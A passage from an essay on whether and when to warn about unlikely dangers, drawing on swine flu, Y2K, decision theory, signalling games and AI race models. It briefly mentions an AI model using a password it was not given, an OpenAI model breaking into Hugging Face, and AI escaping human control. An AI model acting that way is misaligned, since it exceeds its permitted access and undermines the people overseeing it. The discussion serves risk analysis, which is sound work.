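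The government's vaccine advisers met in March. Most wanted to vaccinate the whole population as soon as possible. One suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, because it seemed unwise to inject 200 million people unnecessarily. According to the minutes, the advisers never really discussed this idea. In some accounts, David Sencer, director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), discussed it with a few members during a break, and they thought distributing the vaccine would take too long once people had begun to fall ill.

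This objection was serious because in 1957 the epidemic had arrived early, when only about a quarter of the vaccine doses had been used. Sencer's memorandum to the government set out four options, ranging from leaving the matter to drug companies to a full federal programme, but none was to make the vaccine and wait. He recommended that the federal government buy 200 million doses and let the states organise the injections.

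White House budget officials asked how likely the virus was to return, how bad an epidemic would be, and whether scientists really agreed. President Gerald Ford then called in leading experts, who voted unanimously to go ahead, though many of them felt that he had already decided. On 24 March Ford announced the programme and asked Congress for $135 million. He later explained that it was better to "gamble on the side of caution".

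Doubts about the virus soon appeared. British researchers gave it to six volunteers, and only four developed symptoms, all minor. A study in monkeys also suggested that the disease was mild. Sencer later said that officials had reconsidered the programme three times, but the programme continued.

About 40 million people had received the swine flu vaccine when doctors began to report cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that can cause paralysis. By mid-December the CDC knew of 107 cases, six of them fatal. The disease had affected between one in 100,000 and one in 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million others. At those rates, 40 million vaccinations would lead to between 200 and 400 cases. The CDC suspended the programme, and swine flu did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter.

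The federal government had spent more than $100 million, and state and local agencies about $24 million. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed. The government paid $83 million in compensation. Including legal and administrative expenses, the lawsuits probably cost about as much as the vaccinations. Newspapers and broadcasters accused officials of incompetence and waste. The programme also had some lasting benefits, including a national disease surveillance system and better knowledge of Guillain-Barré syndrome.

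The decision to prepare was better than its outcome suggests. The 1957 and 1968 epidemics had cost the American economy $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If the vaccine would have averted half of such a loss, the warning threshold under the cost-loss rule is 4% to 7% with the programme's planned budget, or 6% to 11% with its eventual cost, including the lawsuits. A virus as deadly as the 1918 strain would have justified the programme at a much lower probability. Hansen and Tickner also doubt that the programme was an overreaction, given what scientists knew at the time.

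The worse mistake was to treat making the vaccine and injecting it as a single decision. Making it was urgent and could harm almost no one. The injections caused the illness and most of the lawsuits, and they became harder to justify with each month that passed without a second outbreak. Storing the vaccine would have been risky too, because a fast epidemic might have spread before clinics could vaccinate enough people. Still, a plan to begin injections at the first confirmed outbreak outside Fort Dix would have cost most of the $135 million but probably wouldn't have led to any deaths.

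### Y2K

The year 2000 problem, or Y2K, is the standard example of the preparedness paradox. Governments and companies around the world spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that might have read 2000 as 1900. When few major failures followed, critics took this as proof that the danger had been exaggerated.

Engineers could test for Y2K faults by setting the clock forward on a copy of a program, whereas swine flu forecasters had to wait for the next winter. The engineers found many real faults, and some that they missed did harm. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women after the new year and gave more than 150 of them wrong results for the risk of Down's syndrome. Y2K was not a false alarm as defined here, because some of the predicted harm would have happened if nobody had responded.

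The critics' one good argument is that Italy and Russia began their repairs late, spent far less than the United States or Britain, and suffered no disaster either. This suggests that the most cautious countries paid for some repairs that weren't worth the money. But the comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because countries that depended less on old software had less to repair, and foreign suppliers had already fixed many of the programs they used. Most likely, the danger was real and some of the spending was excessive.

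### How to judge someone who warns of unlikely events

Neither swine flu nor Y2K shows by itself whether the people who gave the warning had good judgement. Even a long run of warnings that pass without harm may be weak evidence about the judgement of someone who gave each danger a low probability. Suppose a researcher warns of 20 independent dangers and gives each a 5% probability. If those probabilities are correct, there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 causes harm. For 100 such warnings, the chance is only 0.6%.

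An exaggerator is therefore hard to catch. If each danger really had a probability of only 1%, there would be an 82% chance that none of 20 warnings came true, so this record is only about 2.3 times as likely for the exaggerator as for the accurate researcher. It takes about 73 warnings in a row that don't come true before the record is 20 times as likely.

This assumes that the dangers are independent. If every warning depends on the same theory, and the theory is wrong, they will all fail together. Twenty warnings that come to nothing should then count as closer to a single failed prediction. The researcher should also have become less confident after each one, rather than continuing to announce 5% for the same reason.

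But a run of safe outcomes can sometimes make the next step more dangerous. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a hypothetical doctor whose patient keeps taking larger doses of an experimental drug. The doctor objects to 100 milligrams, but the patient is fine, and the same happens at the next dose. Each objection looks foolish afterwards, until a dose harms the patient.

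The patient is right that the drug looks safer than it did, but the doctor is also right to be more worried about the next dose. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the drug is safe at all ten planned doses, and otherwise the first harmful dose is equally likely to be any of the ten. The first dose then has a 5% chance of being harmful. After nine safe doses, the chance that any of the ten is harmful has fallen from 50% to 9%. All of that remaining risk falls on the tenth dose, so it is nearly twice as risky as the first dose was.

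Several people had asked Grace whether AI safety researchers had cried wolf over earlier GPT models. In *how much should the ideal person cry wolf*, Grace proposes collecting detailed records of the predictions a person or movement has made and scoring them. Grace does not specify a scoring rule. A common choice is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A warning that gives a harm a 5% chance scores 0.0025 if the harm doesn't occur and 0.9025 if it does. Forecasters get the best average score by stating the probability they believe, so the rule gives them no reason to exaggerate or understate a risk.

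The choice of scoring rule matters a great deal for rare dangers. Suppose someone gives a hundred warnings, each with a probability of 5%, and five come true. The warner's average Brier score is 0.0475. A colleague who dismissed every danger as impossible would score 0.05, almost as good, despite being wrong about all five disasters. The logarithmic score, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, penalises confident mistakes much more heavily. Under this rule, the warner averages 0.20, and a colleague who put every danger at 0.1% averages 0.35. Anyone who called a disaster impossible gets an infinitely bad score if it happens. People who offer reassurance should be scored by the same rule as people who warn.

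Rules about false alarms don't work on vague warnings. A reader of *how much should the ideal person cry wolf* pointed out that the safest way to keep a reputation is to predict disaster without a timetable. Another replied that listeners ignore people who do this. The second reader is right about careful listeners, but someone who has said for 20 years that a crash is coming can still get a lot of attention when one happens.

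A warning that others can score needs a specific event, a date, a probability, and preferably someone neutral to decide whether the event happened. If there is no obvious date, the warner can give a probability for each year. A 5% chance each year amounts to about 40% over ten years. The warner should also give one probability if people respond to the warning and another if they don't. The researcher with the four odd test runs might put the chance of a serious break-in within six months at 5% if the company releases the model as it is, and 1% if it retrains the model first. If the company retrains the model and no break-in happens, nobody can count the 5% as a failed prediction.

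Scoring would also correct a bias against warners. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants, including local policymakers, AI researchers and legal experts. People were reluctant to warn of unlikely disasters because they expected to be blamed if nothing happened. This fear was realistic, since people, even judges and lawyers, considered the same warning less justified when the harm did not occur. Warners who had said how likely the danger was received less blame.

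Researchers can't build a track record of predicting extinction, because it can happen at most once. The best substitute is to score their predictions about nearer events that depend on the same reasoning, such as whether the next model will use a password it wasn't given. A good record on those makes a researcher more credible about how AI models behave, but is weaker evidence about whether that behaviour would lead to a catastrophe.

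### From tornadoes to unprecedented dangers

In July 2020, sirens and loudspeakers in Carnation, Washington, warned that the 200-foot dam above the town had failed. The dam has never failed; workers had set off the system by mistake. People fled, traffic jammed, and one resident, Collienne Becker, stood in her driveway expecting to drown. Seven more false alarms followed over the next four years. Becker told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time the siren sounded and found that nobody else was coming.

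The cry-wolf effect seems much stronger in Carnation than in the tornado surveys, though the evidence from Carnation is only a few people's accounts. JungKyu Rhys Lim, who led the southeastern surveys, told Nautilus that how people respond to tornado warnings in places used to them may be a poor guide to how people respond to an unprecedented dam failure.

There are good reasons for a difference between tornado warnings and warnings about a danger that has never happened. About one tornado warning in four is followed by a tornado, which reminds people why the warnings exist. Sheltering usually takes a few minutes, and people can check the warning by looking at the sky or turning on the television. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) distinguishes between learning about a risk from descriptions, such as warnings, and learning from experience.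 Experience sometimes supports a tornado warning, but when a danger has never happened, people have only experienced it not happening.

Warnings of an AI catastrophe are more like the dam siren, because responding to them can require far more than an hour in a cellar and most listeners can't check the danger for themselves. The tornado studies may therefore underestimate how quickly the public would stop responding to repeated warnings about AI. They are an even poorer guide to warnings given to a regulator or a company's board, whose members can question the researcher and examine the evidence. Nobody has run a comparable study of such audiences.

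Volcanoes are a closer comparison, since large eruptions are rare and evacuations are expensive. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* cites the 1976–77 evacuation around La Soufrière, a Caribbean volcano. The feared eruption did not come, but later reviewers judged the evacuation justified. Failures to warn of eruptions at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia and Whakaari in New Zealand brought lasting criticism. The paper suggests that people lose trust fastest when they take each alert as a prediction that an eruption will happen, and it recommends presenting alerts as signs of higher risk.

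Carnation's loudspeakers, by contrast, announced as fact that the dam had failed. After one false alarm, residents knew the system could be badly wrong, and after eight they had good reason to doubt it. A researcher who gives eight separate warnings, each with a stated probability of 5%, should expect about a two-in-three chance that none of the events happens.

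## Reasons to hold a warning back

A researcher can believe that a danger is real and near and still think it is the wrong time to warn people. Better evidence may be on its way. It may be worth saving people's trust for a worse danger, politicians may listen only after a disaster, and the one alarmed person in a team may be mistaken. Each of these arguments for holding back applies to only some warnings.

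### Waiting to learn more

Keeping a choice open is valuable when new information is coming, a benefit economists call option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described it in 1974 for land that someone might build on, as did Claude Henry the same year. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) sets out the simplest version. Society can build on a stretch of wild land now, which can't be undone, or leave it alone and decide later, when it will know what each use is worth.

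Suppose the wild land is worth 50, and developing it will prove to be worth either 100 or 20, with equal chances. Development is worth 60 on average, so anyone who had to decide today would build. Someone who waits to learn the value can build if it is 100 and keep the wilderness if it is 20, which is worth 75 on average. The difference, 15, is the option value. Fisher points out that it exists only if the decision maker learns something by waiting and can still act on it.

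The same reasoning applies to a warning. Suppose a response costs 10 and would avert a loss of 100 that has a 20% chance of occurring. Responding now has an expected value of 20 − 10 = 10. If waiting would show for certain whether the threat was real, people would respond only when it was, gaining 90 in one case out of five. Waiting would therefore have an expected value of 18.

However, the point of no return may pass while they wait. If h is the chance of that happening when the threat is real, waiting is worth 18(1 − h), which beats responding now only if h is below 44%. In the notation of the cost-loss rule, with a response that averts the whole loss, waiting wins if

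h < C(1 − p)/(p(L − C))

Under this formula, the greater the burden of a response, the longer someone can wait before asking for it. If the burden were 1 instead of 10, the limit on h would fall from 44% to 4%. Suppose that, if the threat is real, the point of no return has a 5% chance of passing each month. Someone could then wait up to 11 months for certainty before asking for the response with a burden of 10, but less than one month before asking for the one with a burden of 1.

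Waiting rarely brings certainty. If it brings only a test that catches 90% of real threats and also flags 20% of false ones, the limit for the expensive response falls from 44% to 28%.

### When delay is the irreversible choice

In the land example, acting was the irreversible step, but with a dangerous technology it may be failing to act. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) studies a case where waiting can do permanent harm, using a lake that sewage is slowly filling with nutrients. If the pollution stops early enough, the trout recover after some years, but if it stops too late, another species has taken their place and the trout may never return, even in clean water.

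Fisher and Hanemann call a period critical if failing to act during it means that acting later could never be worthwhile, whatever people learn in the meantime. Later information is then useful only to those who have already acted, because they can remove controls that prove unnecessary. The prospect of learning more therefore strengthens the case for acting now, whereas option value is usually a reason to wait.

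If the damage becomes irreversible only after a lag, the prospect of learning more can favor either waiting or acting now, because people still have time to use what they learn. A researcher who wants to wait therefore has to judge whether the present period is the critical one. For the model with the stray password, the critical period could be the three weeks before release if the company plans to let anyone download the model, because it can't recall the copies. If the company will run the model only on its own computers, it can withdraw the model later, so waiting is less risky.

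Responses can be irreversible too. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, points out that a power company can't get its money back after installing equipment to clean its smoke. This is a reason to wait, although lasting damage to forests and lakes is a reason to act early. In one version of Pindyck's model, society should wait until the harm from each unit of pollution is γ/(γ − 1) times what ordinary cost-benefit analysis would require. This threshold rises as the future becomes more uncertain, because γ gets closer to 1. With a discount rate of 4% and a cost of pollution that fluctuates by about 20% a year with no trend, γ is 2, so the harm has to be twice as large.

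That doubling applies only if the policy is permanent and its cost can't be recovered. A call for a permanent ban fits this description fairly well, but a request to delay a release by two weeks doesn't. Publishing a frightening result is also hard to undo, which is a reason to be surer before telling the public than before telling a colleague.

All these calculations assume that information arrives whether or not anyone acts. Fisher and Hanemann note that the case for acting is stronger if acting itself produces useful information. Private warnings often produce it, because a colleague who hears about the four odd runs may repeat the test or remember something similar in an older model. A researcher who waits in silence may know no more after a month.

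### Would a later pause be more useful?

Another argument for patience is that safety research may become more productive as AI improves, which would make a later pause in AI development more useful. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, tests this with a model of a company that divides its computers among serving customers, building stronger AI and doing safety research. The scenario starts when AI can fully automate software engineering. At full speed, AI surpasses the best human experts at nearly everything 18 months later, with a 75% chance of a catastrophe before then. These figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, not measurements.

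Gan measures danger as a hazard, the chance per month of a catastrophe if none has happened yet. Hazards add up over time, and a total of H means a probability of 1 − e^(−H), so 75% corresponds to a total of 1.386. If the company stops improving its AI for a short time and then carries on as before, each month of pause reduces the total by

mA − w

Here m is the rate at which safety research reduces later danger, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of the AI that already exists. At the start, with the usual amount of safety research, a month's pause is worth 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. As development continues, A falls and w rises. From month 15.9, pausing does more harm than good, because a month with the existing AI adds more hazard than a month of safety research removes from what lies ahead.

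Gan then compares starting dates for a 12-month pause in which the company switches the computers it was using to build stronger AI to safety research. Starting immediately cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. No later date does better, even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end. Waiting helps noticeably only if half of what researchers learn early also goes out of date as models improve. The best starting date is then a little after month 9, but the chance of catastrophe is only slightly lower, at 27% instead of 30%.

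The exact numbers deserve little confidence, but the asymmetry matters. Even under assumptions chosen to favour waiting, an early pause loses only three percentage points. The warning also has to precede the pause by as long as governments take to respond. If they need 18 months to impose a pause that should start at month 9, somebody has to warn them nine months before the scenario begins.

### Saving trust for a worse danger

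In 2023 AI scientists and company heads began to say publicly that AI might drive humanity extinct, and political leaders promised to look into it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who shared the concern, worried that the warnings had succeeded too soon. He thought AI that could threaten humanity was most likely more than ten years away, and perhaps 20 or 30. He expected that by 2028 people would have seen AI's benefits and some of its ordinary harms, but nothing close to extinction. The warnings of 2023 would then look as silly as *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book that many people remember as a failed prophecy of collapse, and leaders would be harder to persuade as the most dangerous period began.

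Ó hÉigeartaigh still thought researchers were right to speak out, because the necessary research and laws might take decades. He wanted them to say plainly that nobody knew the date and that it was probably more than ten years off. He also advised them to prepare for a backlash against the politicians who had spoken up, and to work with people who study AI's present harms, because those people would probably look right in five years.

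One reader replied that AI would still be doing impressive things in 2033, so hardly anyone would think the people who gave warnings in 2023 had cried wolf. Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted this as a strong counter-argument. Another reader thought that impressive AI would make the problem worse, because people who enjoyed using it and saw no great disaster would decide that the danger had never existed.

With 2028 a little over a year away, the public has not lost interest. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) cites an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed. Governments did become less willing to regulate, as Ó hÉigeartaigh feared. The US government removed barriers for the industry, Britain's AI bill stalled, and the European Union delayed and trimmed its AI Act. But if a cry-wolf effect had caused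 this, voters should have lost interest too. Industry lobbying explains the change at least as well. By December 2026, the US Congress had three new AI safety bills before it.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument has not been fully tested, because it was about a long lull. There will be no lull if Kokotajlo and Christiano are right about the coming year. If they are wrong, his worry applies to them more strongly than to the people who issued warnings in 2023, because Kokotajlo and Christiano named much nearer dates.

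A rough calculation shows when it is better to stay silent to preserve trust. In the earlier example, responding to the threat now is worth 10, so if 60% of the audience would respond, the warning is worth 6. Suppose a false alarm would cut the response to the next warning from 60% to 50%. This warning has an 80% chance of being a false alarm, so on average it would lower the next response by eight percentage points. Silence is better only if a full response to the next danger would be worth more than 75, or seven and a half times as much as a full response to this one.

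Some later dangers could easily be that much worse, so the argument is sound in principle. But the drop from 60% to 50% is an assumption, and measured cry-wolf effects range from strong to undetectable. Silence can also reduce trust, because people may take the next warning less seriously if the threat proves real and they learn that the researcher knew about it. If that also causes a ten-point drop, the figure of 75 rises to 100.

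Softening a warning can mislead other researchers. Suppose five researchers each privately put a danger at 10%, but say 2% in public to protect their reputations. Like the students in the smoke-filled room, each may take the others' calm as evidence and lower their private estimate. Researchers who want to preserve trust can make a smaller demand or tell fewer people without misstating what they believe.

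### Waiting for a warning shot

The political scientist John Kingdon argued that policy can change suddenly when three things that usually develop separately line up: the problems people worry about, the solutions experts have worked out, and the political mood. This opens a policy window, in which a proposal that had no chance a year earlier can quickly become law. A warning that comes before the window opens may achieve nothing.

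*On Using Crises to Shift Political Will for AI* (2026) gives an example of how little patient advocacy can achieve without a crisis. Nearly everyone, including the industry, supports requiring DNA manufacturers to check whether a customer is ordering a virus. Advocates have asked for such a law for decades, but the latest US bill had sat in committee for more than seven months. No terrorist has recently tried to exploit the gap, so Congress has had more urgent matters to deal with. By contrast, the United States tightened its rules on new drugs because of the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* (2026) adds the example of the Soviet Union's 1957 launch of the Sputnik satellite. Within a year Congress had passed a law putting billions of dollars into education, and by 1959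 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled.

*Will there be warning shots?* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) gives several reasons not to wait for AI's equivalent of Sputnik, though waiting might seem wise. An AI clever enough to destroy humanity would not make a clumsy attempt that people could survive and learn from, so any smaller disaster would almost certainly come from a weaker system. People might then draw the wrong lesson. For example, if a terrorist used AI to create a plague, companies could argue that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against plagues.

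Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that AI companies could learn enough from an accident. After the 1967 Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaky coolant pipe, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. When an AI model misbehaves, its makers usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside it.

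Yudkowsky and Soares use COVID-19 as their historical example. Some biologists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, and experts had long warned that one might escape from a laboratory. A pandemic that may have started that way seemed the perfect occasion to stop such work, yet in August 2025 most of it was continuing, and the subject had become more partisan. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the US government seemed inclined to stop paying for the research. The example is also weaker than it looks because scientists still disagree about whether a laboratory was involved, although Yudkowsky and Soares expect the causes of AI accidents to be disputed too.

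A shock can also lead to action that has little to do with its cause. Terrorists based mainly in Afghanistan organised the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the United States also used the attacks as an opportunity to overthrow the government of Iraq, which some American officials already wanted to do. Yudkowsky and Soares think a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in the same way, but only if people in government were already prepared to push for one.

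Kingdon's theory also favors preparing in advance. According to *The Pre-Positioning Problem* (2026), policy windows are brief and unpredictable, and the groups that shape the resulting laws have already refined their proposals and built relationships. When the thalidomide news broke in 1962, for example, Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies for more than two years and already had a bill before Congress. *You (Yes You) Need a February 2020 Checklist for AI Policy* (2026) urges everyone in the field to write detailed plans for a sudden crisis, and says that some people found such planning very helpful when an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face.

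The case for waiting is strongest for a large public campaign, which takes money and attention and may fail without a crisis to drive it, but it is weak for briefing a few officials, who need to understand the danger before a crisis comes if they are to prepare for it. *The bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) argues that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model opened a short window of attention while policymakers were still worried about the wrong risks. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* recommends making what progress is possible now while drafting rules for when governments care more.

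### Why an accident might not slow a race

Even a clear warning shot might not slow down rivals who are racing each other. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players, each deciding when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays I and, if all goes well, wins a prize V. The chance of that is π. If deployment goes wrong, both players suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them D. The first to deploy therefore expects

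πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the other expects −(1 − π)D, because it gets no prize but suffers equally from its rival's accident. Going first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D may be.

If π is 50%, I is 10 and D is 100, deploying is profitable, counting the risk of catastrophe, only when the prize is worth more than 120. Yet each player will rush to deploy once the prize exceeds 20, for fear that the other will. If a warning shot convinces both players that a catastrophe would cost 200, the threshold for profit rises to 220, but the threshold for rushing stays at 20. A warning shot can even speed up the race if each player believes its own AI is the safer one, because each then has more reason to deploy before the other does.

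Tan treats a warning shot mainly as news about how bad a catastrophe would be. It could also be news about how likely a catastrophe is, which does affect the race. If the players come to believe that π is only 25%, they hold back until the prize exceeds 40. They would still deploy far too soon, since deploying would not be profitable with a prize below 340, but the delay would gain some time.

The result also depends on each player assuming that the other will deploy. Tan contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the period before a race begins. In that model, both sides can hold back, with neither having a reason to start racing, if they would lose more from a catastrophe than they would gain from the lead. If both models are roughly right, information about the danger does more good before the rivals commit to racing than after an accident during the race.

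Once the race has started, Tan's remedy is to change what the players stand to gain or lose. Making the first to deploy owe 40 for an unsafe system raises the prize at which the rush begins from 20 to 60. Giving the loser a quarter of the prize raises that threshold from 20 to 40, and splitting the prize equally ends the rush. An accident could persuade governments to impose rules like these, but only if someone had already explained to them why alarm alone would not be enough.

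### The most alarmed person speaks first

If ten researchers independently examine a harmless model, and each has a 5% chance of mistaking it for a dangerous one, the chance that at least one raises a false alarm is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes this problem. When any member of a group can take a step alone, the member who values the step most decides for everyone, and that person has probably overestimated its value.

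"The Unilateralist's Curse" describes a group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. None of them is selfish or unusually careless. If a step would do one unit of harm, and people's estimates typically miss by about one unit, a single person will wrongly take it 16% of the time. If four people judge independently, at least one will take it about half the time.

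Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Members of the group can share their evidence, which may settle the disagreement. If they can't talk, each can ask how good the step would look if everyone else had judged it worse, as a sensible bidder at an auction assumes that winning means having overestimated the item's value. Or they can defer to a majority vote, an existing authority, or their best guess of how a vote would go.

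Asking colleagues is especially informative for the researcher with the odd test runs. Suppose each of ten observers has a 50% chance of noticing a real danger and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. If all ten have looked and exactly one is alarmed, that result is about 32 times as likely when the model is harmless as when it is dangerous. If three are alarmed, the result is about 11 times as likely when the model is dangerous.

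But a lone warning is stronger evidence of danger if alarmed people tend to keep quiet. If only one in ten of them speaks up, hearing exactly one warning is between six and seven times as likely when the danger is real as when it is not. The researcher therefore has to find out whether the others examined the evidence and saw no danger, or kept quiet for some other reason.

People may well say nothing because each expects somebody else to speak, which game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose each observer would lose a fifth as much by speaking up as they would if nobody spoke. A lone observer will always speak. In a group of N observers who are all equally willing to leave it to the others, the chance that nobody speaks is (1/5)^(N/(N − 1)), which is 4% for two observers and 17% for ten. Adding observers can therefore make silence more likely when there is a danger, as well as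 making false alarms more likely when there is none.

Bostrom and colleagues also consider groups in which any one member can block a step that needs everyone's agreement. The curse then works in reverse, and the group acts less often than it should. This can easily happen to a warning inside a company. If a sound warning has to pass through four managers, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly stopping it, it will reach the top only 41% of the time.

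The unilateralist's curse is strongest when one person's action determines the outcome, as when someone publishes details that attackers could use. It hardly applies to telling a manager who can check the evidence and say no. A public warning without dangerous details falls in between, because nobody can withdraw it but governments and companies still have to decide whether to respond.

An obvious objection to deferring to the group is the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in 1971. Most of the officials who could have leaked them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the unilateral acts that turned out well and forget the rest, and that a fair vote might include outsiders whom the decision affects. They also accept that deferring to the group makes matters worse when people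 are already too reluctant to act alone.

AI companies may discourage warnings, since staff there have lost jobs and risked fortunes by speaking out. A vote among current employees would also leave out people who resigned because they thought the work was too dangerous. The unilateralist's curse is therefore a better reason for an AI researcher to consult widely than to stay silent.

In 1974, a group of biologists became concerned about combining DNA from different organisms and agreed to stop the experiments until they could discuss the risks together. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

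## Warnings from companies and rivals with something to gain

The biologists who stopped their DNA experiments in 1974 were calling for a halt to their own work, so they had little to gain from exaggerating. AI companies have more to gain, because a company that calls its technology dangerous also implies that it is powerful, and the rules it asks for may hurt smaller competitors more than the company itself.

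Suppose a neutral researcher would warn about 60% of dangerous models and 6% of harmless ones. The warning is ten times as likely when the danger is real, so it would raise a listener's probability of danger from 10% to 53%. Now suppose a company has equally accurate researchers, but it warns whenever they are alarmed and also in half of all other cases, because the publicity helps sales. It will warn about 80% of dangerous models and 53% of harmless ones. Its warning is only about 1.5 times as likely when the danger is real, so it raises the probability from 10% to 14%. The company's researchers may have seen the same evidence as the neutral researcher, but listeners can't tell whether evidence or marketing led to the warning.

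### What words alone can convey

Economists call a message cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by sending it and the listener can't check it. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much information cheap talk can convey when the speaker and the listener want different things.

In a simple version of their model, a danger's severity is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100, and only the warner knows it. A regulator chooses how strongly to respond, also from 0 to 100, and wants the response to match the severity. The warner wants a response 10 points above the severity. If the regulator believed whatever number it heard, a warner who saw a severity of 40 would report 50. The regulator would learn to subtract 10, the warner would then add 20, and so on, so the regulator can't believe any exact number.

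A vaguer message can still be credible. Suppose the warner says "mild" when the severity is below 30 and "serious" when it is above. The regulator responds to each message with the average severity it implies, which is 15 for "mild" and 65 for "serious". At a severity of exactly 30, the warner would like a response of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. The warner therefore prefers the response to "mild" below 30 and the response to "serious" above 30, so it has no reason to lie.

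If the two sides differ by b points, the largest number of distinct messages is the largest whole number N for which

2N(N − 1)b < 100

If the warner wants a response one point stronger than the regulator does, warnings can have at most seven distinct grades. A five-point difference allows at most three, and a ten-point difference allows two. At 25 points or more, the regulator learns nothing from the warning. Even with a smaller difference, the regulator can ignore everything the warner says, and the warner then has no reason to choose words carefully. Vagueness also hurts the warner. With a ten-point difference and a severity of 90, the warner wants a response of 100 but gets 65.

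The same word implies a different severity when the speaker has the opposite interest. If a company wants a response 10 points weaker than the severity calls for, the dividing line between "mild" and "serious" moves from 30 to 70. When this company calls a danger serious, the regulator can infer a severity of at least 70, but "mild" could mean anything from 0 to 70. An admission that hurts the speaker therefore deserves more weight than the same speaker's reassurance.

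The model assumes that the regulator knows which way the warner leans, and by how much. Listeners to AI companies disagree about both.

### Warnings that cost something

One way to be believed is to make a sacrifice that no one would make without meaning it. Economists call this a costly signal, an idea Michael Spence developed in the 1970s to explain why employers value degrees. The sacrifice has to be larger than a person would make merely to be believed, but smaller than someone who fears the danger would make to prevent it. Kokotajlo's willingness to lose nearly $2 million of equity was a strong signal for this reason, and so was Coxon's resignation.

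But people who give something up to make a warning show that they are sincere, not that they are right. Their sacrifice may also leave unclear which danger they are warning about. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in autumn 2026 and said that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that Robinson worried mostly about ordinary failures of safety culture, not human extinction. Someone who heard only that another safety researcher had quit could easily have taken the resignation as evidence of extinction risk.

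Companies can send costly signals too. Anthropic had its Mythos model in February 2026 but did not release it generally until June, because the model was so good at finding security holes in software. Until then, it gave selected partners access so they could repair their systems. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a defence by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that the company had probably given up much of a several-month lead. Amodei also cited its refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control and its strict filters on biology questions, which annoy legitimate scientists and which competitors use as a selling point against Anthropic.

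It is hard to know how much a company gives up by taking these steps. Holding back a model also brings publicity, and Amodei acknowledged that a critic could find an ulterior motive for every step. Mowshowitz thought other considerations had forced Anthropic to act in several cases, and we can learn little about what a company believes from a step it had to take.

The best evidence about Mythos was the evidence outsiders could check. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz gives three reasons for believing Anthropic's claim that the model was dangerous: the company had publicly identified numerous bugs, large technology and security firms were cooperating, and a false claim would soon have backfired. A firm that receives a bug report can test whether the attack works, whatever it thinks of Anthropic's motives. No similar test exists for a claim that some future model will escape human control.

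### Two laboratories that don't trust each other

Rivals have a particular reason to be suspicious of a company's warning, because the company gains if it persuades them to slow down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, studies this problem with two competing laboratories. Each has a private early warning system and decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

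The paper's first result is a "hysteresis trap." Hysteresis means that a system's past keeps affecting it after conditions have changed. In this trap, laboratories that are already racing fear losing their position, so they set their thresholds for acting on risk too high, and even a compelling warning fails to produce coordinated action.

The cost-loss rule shows how such a trap could arise. Suppose a safety project costs each of two laboratories 5 and would save it from a loss of 100, so its threshold for acting is a 5% probability of harm. A laboratory that does the project alone also loses a lead worth 35, which raises its threshold to 40%. If both believe the probability is 20%, both would be better off doing the project together, but neither will go first. The same would be true if new evidence raised the probability to 35%.

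*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to the idea that fear of losing drives unsafe choices. How safely players acted depended on their position in the race and their opponents' behaviour. However, these patterns came from analyses the researchers had not planned in advance. The game was also short and tested only risks to the player who took them.

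The second result is that a laboratory can destroy trust in all the evidence it and its rival share if it discloses only the evidence that makes the danger look worst. Suppose each test has a 10% chance of giving an alarming result on a harmless model. Two alarming results from two tests would be strong evidence, since chance would produce them only 1% of the time. But if the laboratory ran 20 tests and disclosed the worst two, chance would produce at least two alarming results 61% of the time. A rival who doesn't know how many tests were run can't tell these cases apart and has to suspect the second.

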